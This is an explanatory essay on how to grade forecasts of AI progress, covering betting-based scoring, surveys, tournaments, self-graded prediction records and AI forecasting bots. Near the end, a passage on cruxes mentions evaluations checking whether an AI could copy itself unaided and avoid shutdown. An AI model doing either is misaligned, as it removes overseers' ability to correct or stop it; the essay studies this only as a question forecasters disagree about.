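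By this measure, the olympiad result was weak evidence. If Yudkowsky had bet $1 at the odds implied by Christiano's 8%, dividing it between the two outcomes according to his own 16%, he would have finished with $2. Putting the whole dollar on a gold medal would have returned $12.50, but under the critic's method only someone certain of a gold medal would make that bet. Yudkowsky would have lost the whole dollar if the models had solved one problem fewer.

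The method also corrects for people who advertise their one good prediction. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 possible causes and finds one with a result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. If she staked $1 on each test, she spent $20 in total and got $20 back on the last one, so she gained nothing. The same is true of a pundit who makes 20 predictions, each with a 5% chance, and reminds everybody of the one that came true.

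Related questions cause less trouble here if the results come one at a time and the forecaster can revise her forecasts. After a surprise in maths, she can raise her probabilities for programming before the critic bets again, and he will profit only if she hasn't raised them enough. But if she made all her forecasts in January and never revised them, multiplying the factors would count one surprise several times.

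A small score doesn't show that the forecaster is good, because the critic may be worse. If he had thought the chance was 40% when it was really 80%, he would have lost nearly all his money betting against a forecaster who kept saying 60%.

### Carlini's readers

Graders usually must wait for outcomes to judge calibration, but the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini found a sign of overconfidence without waiting. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers of his website about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini offered to e-mail participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their forecasts were doing.

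Carlini (2025) examined the answers less than three months later in *AI forecasting retrospective*. One question asked what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI would beat. Readers had given ranges so narrow and so different from each other that at least half of them would be wrong whatever the result. For example, if five people say 60% to 80% and five others say 85% to 99%, at most five can be right, although people who are 90% sure should be right nine times in ten. Any of them could have guaranteed a hit by answering "0% to 100%".

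One such question wouldn't prove much, because even calibrated people miss sometimes, and many of them could miss on the same question. But Carlini found overconfidence on all the questions, which makes it much less likely that calibrated people just happened to miss together. He saw it both in people who expect AI to take everyone's job and in those who think language models will never be useful.

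Most of the outcomes were still unknown, so his method can't show which readers were overconfident, or whether they expected too much or too little of AI. The readers were also volunteers with nothing at stake. Some may have thought "0% to 100%" was a silly answer and given a narrower range than they believed. An interval score would have discouraged them from narrowing their ranges this way.

Experts in an earlier survey seem to have done much better. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 experts when AI would reach various milestones. When Asterisk checked the forecasts in 2023 for *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts' 90% ranges had missed only once, on the video game Angry Birds. Part of the difference may be that a range pooled from hundreds of people tends to be wider than one person's.

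Each of Carlini's participants can judge their own calibration more precisely as their questions resolve. A well-calibrated participant who gave 15 ranges should expect one or two misses. If the questions were independent, she would have only about a 1% chance of missing five or more. But one leap in AI could push several answers out of range at once, so five misses would be a reason for her to widen her ranges, but weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 1% figure would imply.

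## Track records of people and groups who forecast AI

Most of the forecasts by Carlini's readers can't be graded for years, but other people made forecasts about AI that graders can already check. Some of these come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, so it rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned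 to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

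Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but that treats the results as independent. Better language models led to all four, so the real evidence is much weaker. The experts were surprised too, since on average they had given what happened only about a one-in-four chance.

The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

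Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The near tie between experts and superforecasters depends on this mix of questions, since experts were more accurate on the ones about AI benchmarks.

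Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's good average over 38 mixed questions is a poor reason to use it for AI, because it would have done terribly on the MATH benchmark, where scores rose far above their 2022 level.

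The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extending the trend. Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel. Suppose two people give 30% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25, while the midpoint of 60% scores 0.16. But combining can't remove an error that everyone shares, and most participants' forecasts about AI erred in the same direction. If the two people had said 10% and 20%, the midpoint would score 0.7225, hardly better than their average of 0.725.

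Superforecasters had been too cautious about AI in an earlier test as well. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Metaculus forecasters have also underestimated benchmark progress, according to Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes.

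Asterisk checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI experts and judged their predicted timing "just right" overall. Forecasts from a repeat of that survey in mid-2022 were less accurate, because within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do things the experts had expected to take years, such as writing a school history essay.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Its organisers had to void their question about persuasion. The table uses the results that Epoch AI helped analyse. The last column shows the actual gain as a percentage of the gain the median respondent expected, so 100% means progress was as fast as forecast.

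| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
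| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

How accurate the forecasts look depends on whether a grader measures the error in the final score or compares the actual gain with the forecast gain. On SWE-bench, respondents missed the final score by only seven points, but models made little more than half the expected progress. On OSWorld, respondents missed by almost 13 points, but the actual gain was proportionally closer to the forecast gain.

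The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's reported 24% was already higher than their median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement could take o3's result into account, and they gave much higher figures, which raised the combined median to 40%.

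Respondents did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of cyber risk from "low" to "medium", 65% for the same rise in autonomy risk, and 30% for a rise from "medium" to "high" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three questions resolved yes. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. This is weak evidence that respondents were bad at such forecasts, because there were only three questions and the organisers settled one at their own discretion. Epoch thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

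The size of the revenue miss is harder to excuse. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of it, because revenue rose about 4.8-fold in the year.

AI Digest recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

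So the survey doesn't show what AI researchers in general, or the public, expected. It tests the forecasts of people whose views are close to those of *AI 2027*. They overestimated SWE-bench scores and how worried Americans would become, but predicted only half the actual revenue. A critic of their views would probably have expected them to overestimate everything. Over that one year, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, so the results give no reason to trust either group more.

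### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly LEAP survey asks about dates from months to decades ahead, so most of its questions are still open, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

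The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a small problem set. A reader noted that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, though not always the same one, and together they had solved three. The jump from one problem to five therefore exaggerates how much AI had improved, though the experts' forecasts were still much too low.

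In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected many such cases in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He compared superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

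| Question | Forecast | What Todd reports |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Past 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
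| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by December 2027 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd's timing affects his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Suppose one panelist had forecast an 80% time horizon of three hours for the end of 2026 and another had forecast 20 hours. The first was wrong by April, but nobody can mark the second wrong until the year is over. A list of failures made before then will therefore consist mainly of forecasts that were too low. LEAP's overtaken forecasts have the same bias. Todd does mention that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, and that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

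The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions ended with 2025. AI did better than the median forecast on four of the survey's five benchmarks, though only slightly better on two of them. This supports Todd's view that forecasts were too low, but suggests a smaller error than his examples do.

Some of his comparisons also need care. He forecast a score of 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and he counts the 94% reached in September 2026 as more than three years early. But Epoch corrected faulty problems in the benchmark after he made the forecast, and 97% may have been impossible for any model on the old version. His forecast for the end of 2026 was too low regardless of the correction, since AI passed it in 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, while the institute gave at least 33%. His forecast of 23% for 2026 was too low by either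 figure.

Todd graded his own forecasts and reported the bad ones. Of the five formal forecasts he made for LEAP, three were inside his stated ranges and two were much too slow. He also graded a March 2025 article in which he had described what would happen if trends continued. He counts about three of its figures as on track and three or four as too slow, but admits that they weren't formal forecasts, so he had to decide what counted as a prediction as he graded.

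Other forecasters can learn from his account of what went wrong. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a jump from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. He had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

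LEAP's panelists have changed their minds too. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed in May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier.

People disagree about whether the repeated underestimates need a special explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting experts treat the misses from 2022 to 2026 as a single error, because AI's abilities rise together, and expect it not to recur. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting a little, works badly for AI.

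The second view looks stronger. If a single surprise had made the forecasts too low, forecasters should have done better after seeing it. But Steinhardt's superforecasters underestimated progress again in their second year, and LEAP's experts underestimated it in late 2025, after language models had beaten expectations for three years. Forecasters may still be able to learn to avoid the error, since Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected his two mistakes.

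### People who grade themselves

The investor Nathan Benaich and his team end each annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and grade them in public a year later. They never edit the original wording. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

The success rate is 48% if partly right predictions count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. Of the ten predictions of 2025, two were right and five were partly right, so the rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how the partly right ones are counted. Benaich's team advise readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion" and publish a justification for each, so that others can check or dispute it.

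A success rate is also hard to interpret without probabilities. Many of the predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. If a well-informed rival had given the 69 events an average chance of 25%, she would have expected about 17 to happen, and 33 hits would be an excellent record. If her average had been 60%, she would have expected about 41, and 33 would be a poor record.

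Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the team predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and they marked that as a miss a year later, although it happened afterwards. A more generous grader could have called both predictions right but early, and the team could mark them wrong only because the predictions had deadlines.

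The team did better on the plans of AI companies than on politics. In a breakdown of its predictions up to 2024, those about the industry scored 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. But the last two groups contained only four predictions each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score to 63%.

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he posted in August 2021 that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. The *AI 2027* team credits it with predicting models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Those predictions were good, but they are a selection of the story's best. It also predicted that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already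 playing at a strong human level in 2022.

Other parts of the story are harder to grade because they are open to interpretation. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to help divide the internet into rival ideological territories. A grader could call this a success, citing China's firewall and people leaving X for other networks, or count it as a miss because most people still use the same few sites as before. Both readings fit the text, because Kokotajlo didn't specify how divided the internet had to be.

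Company leaders give dates more often than most forecasters, but rarely say what would settle the claim. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was now true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His forecast failed if it covered all the world's programmers, as many listeners understood it, but if it covered only those companies, it came true about a month late at worst.

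Todd suggests reading "in six months" from an AI company leader as six to 18 months, which would have given Amodei until September 2026. This may be sound advice for interpreting company leaders, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate, because it allows up to three times as long as they predicted and Todd came up with it after seeing the results. A sceptic who predicted that something would take three years, when it took one, would be wrong by the same factor.

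Todd also praises Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw how fast AI would improve at maths. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but how much depends on what else he predicted, because someone who makes many bold claims will be right about some of them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions much more favorably than other people did. In 2010 he judged 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), or 86%, to be entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true. When volunteers graded its predictions for 2019, they marked more than half as false.

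Kurzweil could have graded his own predictions honestly and still arrived at 86%. A book has no fixed number of predictions, so the grader has to decide where one ends and the next begins, and splitting a successful passage into five claims produces five hits. An author can also read his own wording generously. If he wrote that people would commonly use some device, he may remember meaning that it would be in the shops, while an outsider sees nobody using one. Armstrong's volunteers had no reputation at stake, which makes their grades more believable, though they could have misread what Kurzweil meant.

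### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Whether it has depends on the contest.

Metaculus runs the most careful comparison. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

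100 × ln(b / p)

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and *p* is the Pros' probability. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column below translates the average score into the typical shortfall in the bots' probabilities, treating every question as yes-or-no.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
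| Autumn 2024 (third quarter) | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Winter 2024 (fourth quarter) | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Mid-2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The bots fell further behind the Pros until mid-2025 and then nearly caught up. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so that a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the shared ones. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

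The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a small lead for either side. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot that season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, scoring −12.08, so combining forecasts helps less when most of the added forecasters are weak.

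AI systems did better on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

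"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't show a difference. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to compare answers to different questions by adjusting for how hard the questions were. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is fair. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise. *Not So Fast* also cites the wide margins by which Pros had beaten bots on Metaculus. That was accurate in July 2026, but in September Metaculus published the spring results, which were much closer.

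Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how a forecaster who copied the prices would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50 points.

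| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models were hardly better than a coin flip without the market price, and when given the price they would have done even better by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both seem to add some information to the market price, but the superforecasters also saw the prices, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved.

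The index can also change when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024, but their published score fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026 because the institute's scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. A reader comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that their forecasting had got worse.

AI had its best result in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. This caution is more credible because its author works with the forecasting company Preseen and so has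 a reason to boast.

Trading profits are harder to judge. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a 55,000-fold gain. By Shafer's rule, a trader with no edge has at most one chance in 55,000 of doing that at fair prices. But if a million people tried, luck alone could produce as many as 18 such winners, and they are the ones newspapers would write about. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, reported a 6% gain on $100,000 since June. That gain is much smaller, but it wasn't picked out from every account on Kalshi.

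None of these contests was mainly about AI progress, and the AI systems seem to share the superforecasters' weakness in predicting it. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Within months, OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

The caution may come partly from the bots' instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for questions about ceasefires and petrol prices. Removing it might not be enough. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI is asked to forecast as if it believed in fast progress, it raises its estimates on every question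 about AI, without working out which ones should change.

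## What near-term results say about long-term claims

Suppose a forecaster predicted AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 well and now says that AI will probably run most of the economy by 2040. Many people would believe her because she was right before. They would be assuming that she was skilful and not just lucky, that her skill extends to questions about 2040, and that whatever made her right about 2026 will also decide what happens by 2040.

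### From last year's score to 2040

Luck matters most when a record is short. A forecaster who finishes near the top one year will usually finish closer to the average the next, because luck was part of her first score. A year of AI results is in effect an especially short record, because one surprise can settle many of the questions. The evidence of lasting skill is better for superforecasters, but it comes from questions that mostly resolved within a year or two.

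Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that people can't practise long-range forecasting by repeatedly predicting, checking and improving. If each result takes 15 years, a forecaster gets about three in a career. Short-range work may also teach habits that hurt long-range forecasts, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and a cautious forecaster expects it to grow only 1.8-fold. Her forecast is 10% too low after one year, which might seem good, but 77% too low after 14 years.

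Forecasters who do well in one subject can do badly in another, even on short-term questions. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, but Todd found that they and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

A forecaster's near-term score can be a weak guide to her long-term skill, because two imperfect correlations multiply. Suppose, to use invented figures, that last year's score has a correlation of 0.5 with lasting skill at one-year questions, and that this skill has a correlation of 0.3 with skill at questions about 2040. Someone who finished two standard deviations above average last year was ahead of about 98% of people. If nothing else links her score to the long-range questions, our best guess is that she is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3, standard deviations above average on them, which would put her ahead of about 62%.

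The assumption that the same causes drive near-term and long-term outcomes can fail even for a highly skilled forecaster. She may have been right about 2026 because she extrapolated from benchmark scores. Whether AI runs most of the economy in 2040 also depends on electricity, the law and how much work firms are willing to hand over, and benchmark scores contain little information about those factors.

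Near-term events can still be evidence about the long term, whoever predicted them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of the LEAP panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So these experts think that AI's progress by 2030 should change the long-run estimate about fivefold. This is a good reason to watch AI's progress, but a weaker reason to trust the people who forecast it best, because someone who correctly predicts rapid progress can still be wrong about its consequences.

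### Accuracy and views on risk

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let researchers look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If the more accurate participants had mostly sided with one group, an outsider might have done the same.

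After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and the probabilities people gave to these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants gave much the same estimates as participants overall.

This result compares people's short-run accuracy with their long-run opinions, and nobody knows yet which of those opinions are accurate. It therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. The best short-run forecasters might also be better judges of extinction risk on average, although they disagree about it as much as everyone else does. Researchers need long-run results to find out, and the institute plans to compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

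The test was also too weak to rule out a moderate link. A score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as only 0.15 (0.3 times the square root of a quarter). With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the scores are an even noisier measure of skill at forecasting AI.

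Views on risk are hard to measure too. In a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants much less, since the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect would make any link between views on risk and accuracy harder to detect.

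A simpler reason to expect a low correlation is that people who make similar forecasts get similar scores whatever happens. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. Their scores on those indicators therefore can't show which of them to trust about extinction.

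The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this is weak evidence that their higher estimates of risk deserve more trust. Those results largely had a single cause, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Another commenter on the announcement looked for forecasters who had done very well two years in a row in a contest held by Scott Alexander. The three or so he found all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He warned that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters might share a social circle.

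### Events that separate two views

Forecasters can learn more from a *discriminating event*, one that will be settled soon and has clearly different probabilities under rival views. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by 2028 under the "fast" view of AI and a 20% chance under the "slow" view, and a reader initially considers the two views equally likely.

| | Fast view | Slow view | Reader's odds, fast to slow |
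|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 60% | 20% | 3:1 |
| It doesn't happen | 40% | 80% | 1:2 |

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 60/20 in the first row and 40/80 in the second. A reader who began at 1:9 against the fast view would move to 1:3 if the event happened and 1:18 if it didn't. If both views had given the event 60%, the ratio would be one in either case and the odds would stay the same, however dramatic the event was.

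The same calculation can be applied to a claim about 2100. Suppose the fast view puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the slow view puts it at 0.1%. The undecided reader's estimate is halfway between, at about 10%. It rises to 15% if the event happens and falls to 6.7% if it doesn't, so even a clear win for one side leaves the reader some way from either side's estimate. The 3:1 ratio applies in full only if the 60% and the 20% really follow from the two views. If they are hasty guesses by one supporter of each, the result is more a test of the guesses than of the views.

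The tournament has some events like this still to come. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one. Both groups expect that he won't, in which case we will learn almost nothing about which group forecasts better.

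Events that two sides forecast very differently are hard to find, as Christiano and Yudkowsky discovered before they settled on the mathematical olympiad. The event must also bear on the long-run claim. A sceptic who gives a benchmark result only a 20% chance may be surprised when it happens and still see no more danger than before.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people "concerned" about AI risk to look for events that would matter to both sides. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff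 at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also proposed *cruxes*, which are events that would change their own estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of these cruxes were to be settled by 2030.

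| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about such behaviour but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. If none came, the concerned side would worry less, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups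 by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

An invented example shows why even a good crux does so little. Take one person from each side and one event.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 26% | 0.4% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 16% | 0.05% |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 0.12% |

Each person's estimate today is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The gap between them is now 19.9 points. It will grow to 25.6 if the event happens, because the concerned person's estimate rises by more points than the sceptic's, and shrink to about 16 if it doesn't. If we give the event a 30% chance, midway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 18.8 points, about 5% smaller than today's. In general, the expected reduction is

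½ × (difference in the chances they give the event) × (sum of their two swings)

where a swing is the difference between a person's two later estimates. Here that is ½ × 0.2 × 10.35, or about one point. If both gave the event the same chance, the expected gap wouldn't shrink at all, however much each of them cared about the answer.

The sceptic's change has to be small because her estimate starts so low. If she gives the event a 20% chance, it can raise her estimate to at most 0.6%. Any higher, and her current estimate, which averages over both outcomes, would already be above 0.12%. She could jump to 12% only after an event she had thought at most 1% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest looking for such "red flags", which would change one side's mind a lot but probably won't happen. Measuring the change in percentage points also makes her look more stubborn than she is. In the example,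 the event would more than triple her estimate and cut the ratio between the two estimates from 167 to 65.

Many popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities. The concerned side cared most about research on controlling AI's aims, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both sides would also find it very informative if their own peers changed their minds. This may be sensible, since peers notice things one misses, but it would also allow a whole group to stay wrong.

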